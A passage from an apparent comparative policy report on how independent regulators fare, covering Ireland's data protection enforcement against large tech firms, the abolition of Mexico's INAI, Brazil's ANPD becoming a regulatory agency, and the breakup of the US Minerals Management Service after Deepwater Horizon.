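The GDPR, which replaced the directive in May 2018, built on the rulings. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) lists what a member state must now provide: freedom from direct and indirect influence, a separate annual public budget, enough money and staff for the work, and a transparent way of appointing members. The authority chooses its own staff, and only the authority directs them. These rules add to the minimum four-year terms and the limits on dismissal.

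Most of the add-on designs in Asia and Africa would fail this test. Singapore's commissioner is a senior manager of the host agency, and the host pays for the work. An EU country could still give its DPA a second job, provided that nobody outside the authority controls its staff, money or decisions. Hungary, for example, combined data protection with freedom of information. The US Supreme Court reached almost the opposite result in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

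### Why the big cases go to Dublin

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the DPA of the country where it has its main establishment. This lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the DPAs of other affected countries can object. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit. The EDPB's ruling binds the lead authority. There were 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and 572 final decisions in 2025, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

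Eight technology companies, including Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft, account for 87% of the cross-border complaints that reach Ireland, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2023). Many settled in Ireland years before the GDPR existed, drawn by low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce, so their presence alone does not prove that they wanted a lenient regulator. But it means Ireland's economy depends on the companies its DPA has to punish.

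### Facebook and Instagram, from complaint to fine

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Google. All four had asked users to accept new terms or lose the service. The French authority took the Google case, because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and fined the company €50 million in 2019. The other three complaints went to the Irish authority.

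Facebook's owner, now called Meta, no longer relied on users' consent for personalised advertising. It argued that the ads were part of the service promised in its contract with each user, so it needed no separate permission. In October 2021 the DPC sent the other authorities a draft decision on Facebook. The DPC found that Meta had not explained its use of data clearly, but accepted that a contract could in principle justify the ads. It proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

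The DPC consulted 47 other authorities on its draft decisions about Facebook and Instagram, and ten objected. They argued that personalised advertising was not necessary to run a social network, so the contract could not justify it. The DPC disagreed, and the dispute went to the EDPB. In December 2022 the EDPB agreed with the objectors about the contract and told the DPC to raise the fines. On 31 December the DPC fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram. The Facebook fine was almost six times the top of the range the DPC had proposed, and it came more than four and a half years after the complaint.

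The EDPB had also told the DPC to open a new investigation into how the two services used sensitive data. The DPC refused and sued the EDPB, arguing that a board of its peers could not order an independent authority to investigate. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC, so a lead authority's independence from governments does not protect it from orders by the other DPAs.

Meta meanwhile changed its legal justification and continued to show the ads. In July 2023, Norway's authority used an emergency power to ban the practice in Norway, and the EDPB then told the DPC to impose a ban across Europe. Meta now lets users choose between accepting the ads and paying for a subscription. Its court challenges to the EDPB's rulings on Facebook and Instagram were still open when the EDPB published its 2025 report.

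### Budget, staff and unpaid fines

The DPC has grown quickly since it was a small office in a provincial town:

| Year | Budget | Staff | Fines imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | €1.9 million | 27 | none (no power to fine) |
| 2018 | €11.7 million | 110 | none |
| 2022 | €23.2 million | 196 | just over €1 billion |
| 2025 | €29.1 million | 295 | €531 million |

The DPC's yearly fines peaked at €1.55 billion in 2023 and fell to €652 million in 2024. Its budget is now about €5.40 per Irish resident, many times what South Korea or California spends per person. But the DPC leads investigations on behalf of people across the EU. Its budget comes to about 6 cents for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, close to what the FTC spends on privacy per American.

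The DPC's workload is growing faster than its staff. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, and 11,734 concluded cases. The DPC attributes some of the extra volume and complexity to people using AI to write complaints. Its newest commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, told a privacy conference that staff growth "has plateaued" (Bracy, 2026, *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*).

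By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Under Irish law a court must confirm a fine before the DPC can collect it, and an appeal delays confirmation. Sweeney said that 13 of the 15 large inquiries the DPC had concluded were in litigation. Facebook had agreed to pay the FTC's penalty in a settlement, while the DPC has imposed its fines without such agreements and has to defend them. Any money collected goes to the Irish treasury, so the DPC does not gain financially by imposing or collecting more.

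Large investigations are also slow. The inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China took about three and a half years and ended in April 2025 with a €530 million fine. The LinkedIn case, over targeted advertising, took more than six years from the complaint to a €310 million fine in October 2024.

The Google location case took longer still. Consumer groups complained in 2018 about how the company tracked people's movements, and the DPC opened an inquiry in February 2020. On 21 September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million and ordered it to comply within six months, after finding, among other things, that two Google features had used location data unlawfully and unfairly (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The inquiry covered conduct only up to 4 February 2020. Google had changed several of its practices by the time of the fine, according to The Irish Times' *Google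 fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), so the order had less left to correct.

Sweeney blames much of the delay on Ireland's common-law courts, which examine a regulator's procedures closely. She expects the current cases to set precedents that will speed up later ones. She also considers fines less useful than orders to change a product, citing Instagram and TikTok, which had to make the accounts of users under 18 private by default. Such an order can help millions of teenagers before a court confirms the fine. But companies contest orders too. In June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

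From April 2027, a new EU regulation on procedure will require all lead authorities to produce a draft decision within 15 months in most cross-border cases, with up to 12 more months for the most complex. Every large Irish case described here would have missed that deadline.

### The capture charge

Critics see the delays as part of a pattern of weak enforcement. The ICCL reported in 2023 (summarised in Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*) that the EDPB had overturned 75% of Ireland's decisions in European cases. It also reported that the DPC had closed 83% of its cross-border complaints by "amicable resolution", a settlement with the complainant. Settling is sensible when someone only wants a copy of their data or a locked account restored, but the EDPB's guidelines advise against it for repeat offenders and for practices that affect many people.

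The 75% figure is based on few cases, since the EDPB had adopted only 11 binding decisions across all countries by December 2023, according to EDPB (2023). Other authorities are also more likely to object to a draft about Facebook than to one about a small retailer, so the DPC will lose more votes than it would if it didn't regulate Facebook.

The individual cases are harder to explain away, because the EDPB's involvement led to much larger fines than the DPC had proposed. In December 2020 the DPC proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for unclear privacy notices. In September 2021, after the EDPB had stepped in, it imposed €225 million. The DPC also wanted to order Facebook to stop transferring data to the United States, but not to fine it. The EDPB insisted on a fine, and in May 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR. By the end of 2023, about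 90% of the total value of the DPC's fines came from cases that had gone to the EDPB.

Ireland's conduct in these disputes fits capture, but it also fits a cautious regulator that expected to defend every decision in an Irish court and preferred modest fines it was sure would survive. Either kind of regulator would propose low fines in its first drafts. Once the EDPB and the courts had settled the legal questions, though, a cautious regulator would become bolder, while a captured one would look for new reasons to be lenient.

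The record since 2023 supports the first explanation somewhat better. The DPC imposed about €1.6 billion in fines between January 2024 and September 2026, on companies including TikTok, Google, LinkedIn and Meta. Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper cited in RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer*. The EDPB did not have to adopt any binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The EDPB takes this as a sign of growing consensus. It could also mean that the other authorities have grown tired of objecting, though the large fines make that less likely. The shift also followed a change of leadership in February 2024, when two new commissioners replaced one, but most of the inquiries behind these fines had begun long before.

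The DPC also acts against the government that funds it. Three of its four large decisions in 2025 concerned public bodies, including the Department of Social Protection, which had used facial matching for the Public Services Card without a sound legal basis. The DPC fined the three bodies a total of €773,000.

The most recent charge is about Sweeney's appointment as third commissioner. She worked on public policy for Meta from 2015 to 2021 and then for the payments company Stripe until 2022. (The open letter from 41 civil society groups gives August 2024 as the end of her work for Meta, but Sweeney's own account and the LinkedIn profile cited in The Record's *Former Meta lobbyist's appointment to Irish data commission 'conflict of interest'* both give 2021.) The government gave her a five-year term from October 2025. One member of her interview panel had worked as a lawyer for technology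 companies, and a rival candidate complained about this, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*. The Department of Justice replied that it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment.

The ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland had failed to ensure an impartial appointment process. It relied on the requirement that a DPA be above any suspicion of partiality, which the Court of Justice had applied against Austria because of its authority's ties to the Chancellery. The ICCL wants the same test to cover ties to a company. According to RTÉ, the Commission replied that it had no power to act on such appointments. Outsiders therefore have little chance under EU law to contest the choice of a commissioner beforehand, even though commissioners are strongly protected from removal once appointed. If the critics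 are right about an appointee, that protection would keep an unsuitable commissioner in office for five years.

Sweeney called a certain amount of scrutiny appropriate. She said that the three commissioners had agreed on her first day that she would stay out of decisions on Meta and Stripe and related matters from her years there, and that regulators need more people with industry experience. Her recusal leaves two commissioners to decide the Meta cases, one more than the DPC had before 2024. It cannot cover indirect effects, however. Sweeney took part in the Google decision, for example, and a ruling on how Google may use location data for advertising also affects what Meta can do. Still, that decision imposed a large fine, and nobody has pointed to a decision that was more lenient because of her past.

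### How other EU authorities compare

Ireland's fines total far more than those of most other European countries, but authorities elsewhere are also active. In the EDPB's figures for 2025, authorities in 30 European countries imposed 2,161 fines worth about €1.16 billion. Ireland and France account for 88% of that amount.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
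| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

Most of the French total came from two cookie fines, €325 million for Google and €150 million for the clothing retailer Shein. Cookies fall under a separate EU law without a one-stop shop, so the French authority did not have to wait for the Irish one. Much of the difference between authorities therefore comes from the rule on who leads a case.

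From 2018 to 2023, an average of 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), which is based on EDPB statistics. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%. Ireland's was 0.26%, but France's was lower, at 0.10%, and the Netherlands had the lowest, at 0.03%. A low rate is therefore weak evidence that the Irish authority in particular is captured. The two authorities that impose the most in total fines both have rates near the bottom.

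Schrems thinks the authorities lack the will to enforce the law. noyb contrasts the 378 fines that Spain's authority issued in 2022, when it received 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there that year. The comparison is unfair, because a camera can prove speeding, while many data complaints involve disputed facts. In Ireland, 42% of complaints concern people's requests for copies of their own data, often in a quarrel with an employer, and half of reported data breaches are letters or emails sent to the wrong person. A fine would be excessive in most of these cases. noyb's stronger evidence is a survey of data protection professionals, in which 67% said that a fine on their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5% said that fines on other organisations would affect their company too.

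The two sides also disagree about whether a lack of money explains weak enforcement. The authorities' combined budget passed €320 million in 2022, twice the 2016 figure, and the ICCL concluded that resources could not be the explanation. noyb makes the same argument about the Netherlands, where the budget rose 62% in four years to almost €37 million in 2023, while fines that year came to under €2 million. But one year's fines are a bad measure of an authority's work, because the total can change sharply from year to year. The Dutch authority fined Uber €290 million in 2024, and its fines totalled €1.2 million in 2025.

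Most authorities say they are short of money and staff. In 2023, 20 of them told the EDPB that their funding was insufficient, and 23 said they were understaffed. *GDPR in Practice* (Riehle, 2024) describes interviews that FRA held with 70 DPA representatives in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. Interviewees from only six countries considered their staffing adequate.

The most common explanation was the number of complaints. The GDPR obliges authorities to respond to each one, however minor, so staff deal with complaints first and have less time for investigations they choose themselves, which are the most likely to find violations that no user has noticed. Authorities also struggle to keep specialists. In at least eight countries, FRA's interviewees described training technology experts who then left for better-paid jobs in private companies. New EU laws, including the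 AI Act, also give authorities more duties but not always more money.

The people making these complaints would benefit from a larger budget, and FRA found that they did not all agree. At two authorities, legal officers said a lack of resources kept them from opening certain investigations, while their managers thought they had enough. But the staffing complaints are specific and match what the Korean and Ukrainian regulators describe.

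Most interviewees said their authority worked independently of government and parliament, but ministers keep some influence through funding. In most member states the DPA must submit its budget request to the justice ministry or another ministry, which may be able to cut the total even if it cannot decide how the authority spends it. In one country that ministry also ran large databases of sensitive personal data. A few interviewees worried that an authority in this position might seem to have a conflict of interest if it never investigated the ministry on its own initiative. Two authorities had waited about two years to receive their annual budgets.

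## Mexico and Brazil: one authority abolished, the other made an agency

EU law forbids Ireland's government from closing its data protection authority, but Latin American governments face no such rule. In March 2025 Mexico closed an authority whose independence was written into the constitution. Six months later Brazil turned an office that had started inside the Presidency into a regulatory agency.

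### Mexico's autonomous institute

Mexico's authority was the National Institute for Transparency, Access to Information and Personal Data Protection (INAI). People could appeal to it when a government office refused to release records, and it supervised how companies and public bodies used personal data. It began in 2002 as a transparency institute within the federal administration, and in 2010 Congress extended its authority to companies' use of personal data. A constitutional reform in 2014 made it autonomous and gave it authority over all three levels of government, according to *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026), a study by the Mexican office of the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19.

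On paper, few data protection authorities were better protected from political interference than INAI. The Senate chose its seven commissioners for seven-year terms, and the President could object to a choice but could not dismiss a commissioner. Government offices had to obey INAI's decisions on access to records, with a narrow exception for national security. INAI had more than 700 staff and a budget of about 1 billion pesos a year, or roughly 40 US cents per resident, to cover both data protection and access to records.

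INAI's weak point was appointments. By April 2023 three of its seven seats were empty, because the Senate had not filled them and the President had objected to two of the Senate's choices. That left INAI one commissioner short of a quorum, and appeals piled up until August, when the Supreme Court let the remaining four meet. In October 2025, after INAI had been abolished, the Court was still considering what should follow from its ruling on the vacancies, according to its case file (SCJN, 2025).

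### The case for closing it

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador announced in January 2021 that his government was studying how to close INAI and give its work to a ministry. He argued that it cost too much, did work that ministries could do and gave its officials privileges ordinary Mexicans lacked. In February 2024 he sent Congress a constitutional amendment to abolish it along with other autonomous bodies.

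The cost argument was weak, since INAI's budget was about one hundredth of one percent of federal spending, and a ministry would also need money to do the same work. Congress could have cut high salaries without closing the institute. The decree that followed required lawmakers to eliminate bodies whose functions duplicated those of others, according to El Reportero de la Comunidad, a local news outlet. Data protection involved little duplication, because no ministry was supervising how companies in general used personal data. A better argument for the change is that voters can hold a president responsible for a ministry, but not for seven commissioners with long terms.

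López Obrador did not have the votes until his party and its allies won large majorities in the June 2024 election. The Senate passed the amendment on 28 November by 86 votes to 40 (Radio Fórmula, 2024), two more than the required two-thirds of those voting. The decree closed seven bodies, including the competition commission and the telecom regulator, according to the news site Animal Político (2024). *Presidential Narrative and Dismantling of the INAI* (Chavelas González and Tovar Mendoza, 2026), a study of presidential speeches from 2018 to 2025, treats the closure as part of a wider erosion of Mexican democracy.

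### One institute becomes many

Congress completed the transfer in March 2025 with three new laws, covering public records, personal data held by government, and personal data held by companies (IDC Online, *Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno asumirá funciones del INAI*, 2025). The main successor is the Ministry of Anti-Corruption and Good Government, which also audits federal offices. In May its minister presented two new units to handle transparency requests and personal data, according to MVS's *Advierte Anticorrupción por riesgo en el uso de datos personales*.

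Some of the oversight went to bodies other than the ministry. Congress's own comptrollers now oversee Congress, a judicial discipline tribunal oversees the courts, and the electoral institute oversees the political parties. The states made similar changes. Mexico went from INAI and 32 local bodies to more than 270 responsible authorities, according to *Nuevo modelo de transparencia* (2026), a briefing by the Mexican research group Fundar. The government called the reform "organic simplification", but it multiplied the number of regulators by about eight. Fundar also lists gains, including a longer list of information that offices must publish without being asked and a plan for specialised courts.

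The best figures on what happened next concern public records. ARTICLE 19 took them from the national platform through which people file requests, and compared the eight months before the change with the eight months after it:

| | August 2024 to March 2025 | April to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for records | 582,415 | 451,082 |
| Requests rejected | 7,529 (1.3%) | 16,340 (3.6%) |
| Requests where offices kept records secret | 2,085 (0.4%) | 1,783 (0.4%) |
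| Complaints about answers | 31,416 | 14,319 |
| Complaints dismissed | 2,311 (7%) | 3,573 (25%) |

Requests fell by 23%, and the share of complaints dismissed more than tripled. Offices did not keep records secret more often, even though the new law increased the permitted reasons for doing so from 13 to 17.

Some of the decline comes from the transition. The new law suspended all proceedings and appeals over public records for 90 days, mostly within the second period. The suspension may also have led people to file complaints too late, which is one of the grounds for dismissal. The platform was also unreliable. It displayed test categories that should have been hidden, and a different page showed 33,927 and 24,677 complaints for the two periods. With those totals, the share dismissed still doubles, from 7% to 14%. ARTICLE 19 was suing over the new law when it published the figures, though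 it says more research is needed to explain the drop in requests.

The law sends many people who lose an appeal to the federal courts, and ARTICLE 19's case shows how long this can take. The group sued in May 2025. The first judge accepted the case, then suspended it a month later after the ministry objected. A second court took it up in August and held a hearing in February 2026, but had announced no judgment by mid-April.

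These figures measure only access to records, so data protection may have done better or worse. The budget and staff for data protection are now part of a ministry with several other jobs, so they are hard to compare with INAI's.

The change in independence is clearer. In February 2024 López Obrador read out a New York Times reporter's phone number at a press conference, and INAI opened an investigation, though his bill to abolish it was already before Congress. A similar investigation today would fall to a minister whom the President appoints and can dismiss. The new chain of command also appears in a judgment quoted in SCJN (2025), in which the Supreme Court ordered the President's branch to instruct the ministry and its transparency unit to carry out the ruling.

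In 2018 Mexico joined the Council of Europe treaty and protocol that had helped persuade Ukraine to close its government-run service. But no court enforces them against a country the way the Court of Justice enforced EU law against Hungary.

### Brazil's 36 borrowed posts

Brazil's Congress passed a general data protection law in August 2018. President Michel Temer vetoed the part that created an authority, arguing that only the executive could propose one. In December he created it by provisional measure, a presidential decree with the force of law that lapses unless Congress confirms it. Congress confirmed the measure in July 2019. The National Data Protection Authority, or ANPD, began work in November 2020 inside the Presidency.

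ANPD could make decisions without anyone's approval, but the Presidency supplied its budget and administration, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It had 36 posts, and all its staff were on loan from other public bodies. The government had created it without any new spending, as Souza (2024) notes in a thesis on its finances. President Jair Bolsonaro appointed its first five directors, three of whom had been army officers.

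The law described this arrangement as temporary and told the government to review it within two years. In June 2022 Bolsonaro issued a second provisional measure, which made ANPD a separate legal entity with administrative autonomy. It still relied on the Presidency for much of its administration and then, starting in 2023, on the justice ministry. In September 2025 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva issued a third measure, which made ANPD a regulatory agency with the same legal status as the telecom and electricity regulators. Congress confirmed that change in February 2026. Directors now serve five years instead of four, and the law created 200 permanent specialist posts.

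Most of the figures on ANPD's growth come from *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Ortunho, 2025), which the agency's president, Waldemar Ortunho, presented to Congress. The number of sanction cases the agency concluded comes from its annual report.

| Year | Legal form | Staff | Budget (R$ million) | Sanction cases concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
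| 2021 | Part of the Presidency | 50 | supplied by the Presidency | 0 |
| 2022 | Separate entity from June | 77 | 38.1 | 0 |
| 2023 | Separate entity | 121 | 36.8 | 3 |
| 2024 | Separate entity | 141 | 23.9 | 6 |
| 2025 | Agency from September | 157 | 14.0 | 0 |

ANPD's budget fell by 63% over the three years in which its staff doubled, and it became an agency in the year its budget was smallest. Accounting partly explains the contrast. Ortunho lists the 2025 sum as discretionary spending, which excludes permanent salaries, and the offices that lend staff to ANPD usually keep paying them. Even so, ANPD had by far the smallest discretionary budget of the 12 federal agencies he compares. The draft 2026 budget gave it about R$15.6 million, but Ortunho estimated that it needed R$24.7 million to maintain its operations and R$39 million to expand. ANPD later reported that its 2026 budget had grown,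 without giving the amount.

Besides limited money, ANPD had problems with purchasing and staff turnover. In 2025 it completed about a third of its planned purchases, against a target of 80%, and more than a quarter of its staff turned over. Staff on loan can return to their home agencies, taking their training with them.

### From R$14,400 to R$153.7 million

ANPD imposed its first fine in July 2023, nearly five years after Congress passed the law. It fined a small telemarketing company R$14,400, less than $3,000. By December 2025 ANPD had applied six sanctions, most of them against public bodies, including the national social security institute. The law lets ANPD warn or publicly name public bodies but not fine them. The average sanction case took 474 days in 2023 and 609 in 2024.

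ANPD had about 140 staff and no agency status, but it could still act fast. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI models on Brazilians' posts, days after the company's new privacy policy took effect. It lifted the ban in August when Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object.

On 25 August 2026 ANPD fined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, R$153.7 million, more than 10,000 times its first fine. It found five violations (ANPD, 2026). TikTok had collected children's data without a valid legal basis, from registered users and from people who watched videos without an account, and had done too little to keep children from signing up. The law caps a fine at R$50 million per violation, so the maximum was R$250 million. ByteDance must also delete the data it collected unlawfully and follow a compliance plan that ends advertising to people without accounts. The company had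 ten working days to appeal to the board.

ANPD's new status does little to explain this fine, because the technical report behind the case dates from 2024, when ANPD was a separate entity with a shrinking budget. Four years of recruiting and the severity of the violations may explain more.

### A regulator that became a host

On the day Lula made ANPD an agency, he also signed a law on children's safety online and named ANPD as its enforcer. The law sets rules for age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising. So a standalone data protection authority became a host agency for another field, the reverse of what happened in Singapore and Zimbabwe.

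In June 2026 ANPD began checking companies' age verification, a priority for the law's first phase, according to Jornal de Brasília's *ANPD começa a fiscalizar se empresas verificam idade de usuários online* (2026). On 7 August it opened a case against the chat platform Discord over the death of a 13-year-old girl, which users had been able to watch live, according to Agência Brasil's *Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados investiga plataforma Discord* (2026). Within a week it had suspended Discord's live streams in Brazil until the company could prove it had effective safeguards for minors, according to Meio & Mensagem's *ANPD suspende transmissões ao vivo do Discord no Brasil* (2026).

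Discord complied but appealed, calling the order disproportionate and offering a compliance plan instead (Maffi, 2026, *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD*). The dispute was still going on in December, when Haikal and Becker (2026), in *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD*, questioned ANPD's power to order the suspension, the order's proportionality and its effect on competition. Answering such questions about a new law leaves an authority with fewer lawyers to work on the existing one.

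Child safety and data protection fit together. ANPD had already inspected platforms' handling of children's data eight times under its 2024–25 priorities, and the TikTok plan must follow the new law's rules on age checks. Child safety is a more natural addition to a data protection authority than data protection is to a telecom regulator, by Hyman and Kovacic's test of policy coherence.

The child safety law's effect on ANPD's focus is harder to measure. In 2025 ANPD issued neither of the two new rules or guides it had planned from its regulatory agenda, but the law arrived only in September and cannot explain most of that year's delay. ANPD then added three child safety projects to the agenda, for a total of 19. ANPD says it has finished one of the 19, a set of guidelines for national data protection policy, and that 17 are still in progress. It also postponed work on safeguards for children's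 data to 2026–27 because of the law. The areas most at risk are those with no link to children, such as data scraping, where two planned projects were already late.

New staff may ease the pressure. ANPD selected up to 213 temporary workers in 2025, who are due to arrive in 2026, and the public examination for the 200 permanent posts has yet to be held. In *Cronologia*, the law firm partners Palhares and Villela (2026) put the potential total at more than 400 people, about eight times the number in 2021.

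AI may be the next addition. A bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would make ANPD the coordinator of national AI oversight, working with ministries and industry regulators. Ortunho told Congress that ANPD was preparing for that role, and the agency has begun a pilot in which three start-ups test AI products under its supervision. In *The Rise of AI Authorities*, Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026) see the choice between extending a data protection authority's mandate and creating a specialised agency as the central dilemma for Latin American countries. They expect the region to adopt broad laws on the European model and then reshape them to fit small budgets and local institutions. Small budgets could be a problem in Brazil, which gave ANPD a second national mandate when the agency could barely pay for the first.

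### How long a regulator lasts

Mexico's experience suggests that a separate body is easier to abolish, because it has a name, a budget and well-paid leaders whom a president can criticise for years. A small unit in a large agency gives critics less to attack. But the decree also closed Mexico's telecom regulator, which oversaw a whole industry. If Mexico had put data protection in its telecom regulator, as Zimbabwe did, the host agency would have been abolished too. INAI was exposed mainly because it was autonomous and the president objected to autonomous bodies. The number of fields it covered mattered little.

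Abolishing INAI was also slow and public. It took almost four years from the President's announcement and required an election victory, a two-thirds vote in Congress and approval by a majority of state legislatures. A minister could quietly shrink a data protection unit inside a ministry. Since 2022, Brazil's authority has been as visible as INAI was and has only grown, partly because lawmakers who needed someone to enforce the child safety law knew it existed.

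Brazil is the more hopeful example because it shows that a regulator that starts out weak inside government can become stronger. Three presidents from rival parties each strengthened ANPD. It helped that the founding law's review clause required its status to be reconsidered, and that Brazil wanted the EU adequacy status that South Korea had sought. Mexico's institute had followed the same path earlier, spending 12 years inside the administration before the constitution made it autonomous. Regulators can also lose a strong position, as INAI's abolition and the American FTC's loss of removal protection show.

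ANPD has less legal protection than INAI had. Brazil's constitution has guaranteed the right to data protection since February 2022, but it does not name the authority, so an ordinary law could abolish ANPD. One of the agency's five directors left when his term ended in November 2025, and the seat was still empty in August 2026, judging by the board listed in *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026). The remaining four directors can still decide cases, but INAI's paralysis also began with unfilled seats.

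## Offshore drilling in the United States: a safety regulator with conflicting jobs

The agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling in the United States had to prevent fatal accidents, which data protection authorities rarely have to do. After 2010, it became a classic example of the danger of giving a safety regulator other jobs.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) belonged to the Interior Department, which manages federal land and the seabed beyond state waters. Some of its roughly 1,600 staff estimated where oil and gas lay, reviewed the environmental effects of drilling and sold leases to areas of seabed. Others wrote safety rules, approved drilling permits and inspected rigs. Companies paid rent on a lease until it produced oil, and then a royalty, a share of the value of what they extracted. A revenue division collected this money, along with payments for oil and gas from federal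 and Native American land.

Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS in 1982 because an earlier division of the work had failed. In *Structured to Fail?*, a doctoral dissertation on regulators with several jobs, Carrigan (2012) recounts that the Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had collected royalties so badly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. The Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases and the Survey supervised them, an arrangement that a congressional committee blamed for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

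In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by the oil company BP, killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up MMS because its three missions conflicted. The jobs have moved several times:

| Job | Before 1982 | 1982 to 2010 | After the split | Since July 2026 |
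|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting royalties | Geological Survey | MMS | Office of Natural Resources Revenue | Office of Natural Resources Revenue |
| Selling leases | Bureau of Land Management | MMS | Bureau of Ocean Energy Management | Marine Minerals Administration |
| Policing safety | Geological Survey | MMS | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement | Marine Minerals Administration |

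There was evidence that MMS had grown too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that staff in one royalty programme had accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies. A 2010 report found that drilling inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted similar gifts, though this had stopped by 2007. MMS also began discussing mandatory safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but the resulting standard stayed voluntary until after the spill.

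Not all of this came from the mix of jobs, because a separate safety agency would have recruited from the same towns. One Lake Charles employee told investigators that "almost all of our inspectors have worked for oil companies" and that they had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

### Why one job can crowd out another

The usual case for splitting such an agency starts from the idea that officials with two tasks tend to favour the one that brings more reward. In government the reward is usually praise, promotion or a larger budget, which tend to follow results that others can count. MMS could tell Congress how many dollars it had collected, but it could not list the accidents its inspectors had prevented, since a year without a spill may mean that the inspectors did well or that the companies were lucky.

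The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom put this reasoning into a model in 1991. In a simple version, a worker finds both tasks equally tiring and earns *a* for an hour of revenue work and *b* for an hour of safety work. If *a* is larger than *b*, the worker spends every hour on revenue. When nobody can measure safety, *b* is close to zero, so even a small reward for revenue pulls the worker away from safety. To avoid this, the employer can stop tying rewards to results or give the two tasks to different people.

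The theory also supports combining tasks when doing one makes the other easier. In *Structured to Fail?*, the 2017 book based on the dissertation, Carrigan points out that researchers often miss this because they treat goals and tasks as the same thing. Selling leases and protecting the sea are conflicting goals, but one environmental study can serve both.

Governments have usually acted on the first half of the theory by separating safety regulation from industry promotion. In 1974 the US Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and overseen its safety. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, Japan took nuclear safety away from the ministry that promoted the industry.

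### A comparison of 144 agencies

Disasters are memorable, so they can make a problem look more common than it is. Carrigan tested whether regulators with other duties generally do worse, using scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme from 2002 to 2008. He counted only the half of each programme's grade, scored from 0 to 100, that depended on whether it had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving better-funded programmes more weight.

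| Type of agency | Number | Average score | Staff who strongly agree that they know how their work relates to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory programmes only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both kinds | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators and 15% lower than the agencies that did not regulate. Their average was 9 points below that of all the others, a gap that would appear by chance less than 2% of the time if the groups performed alike. The gap was 9.5 points when Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and for how conservative or liberal experts considered it, and it was the same size when he controlled for funding and compared agencies within the same department.

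Carrigan also tested several explanations. The difficulty of regulation does not seem to explain the gap, because the pure regulators had the highest scores. Combining jobs does not seem to lower scores in general either. Of six other kinds of programme, only direct government services were associated with significantly lower scores when an agency combined them with something else. The staff survey in the last column of the table shows that people in mixed agencies are less sure what their work is for, but this explains only about 14% of the gap.

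In mixed agencies, regulatory and other programmes scored almost the same, 49.0 and 48.2, so these agencies did worse at both jobs. This does not fit the theory of crowding out, because the regulatory programmes should have scored lower if mixed agencies sacrificed regulation to their other work. But the scores depend on goals that someone could assess, so they would not reflect the neglect of unmeasured goals that the theory predicts.

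The scores have other weaknesses. The budget office worked for President George W. Bush, and agencies with more conservative reputations got higher marks, with a difference of about 11 points between two agencies as far apart in reputation as the Labor and Interior departments. In a review of the book, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that a heavy-handed regulator could score well while doing harm, because the scores measure whether an agency met its goals, not whether those goals were good. The sample has only 11 pure regulators, so a few unusual agencies could change their average a lot. Congress may also have given several jobs to agencies whose work was already harder.

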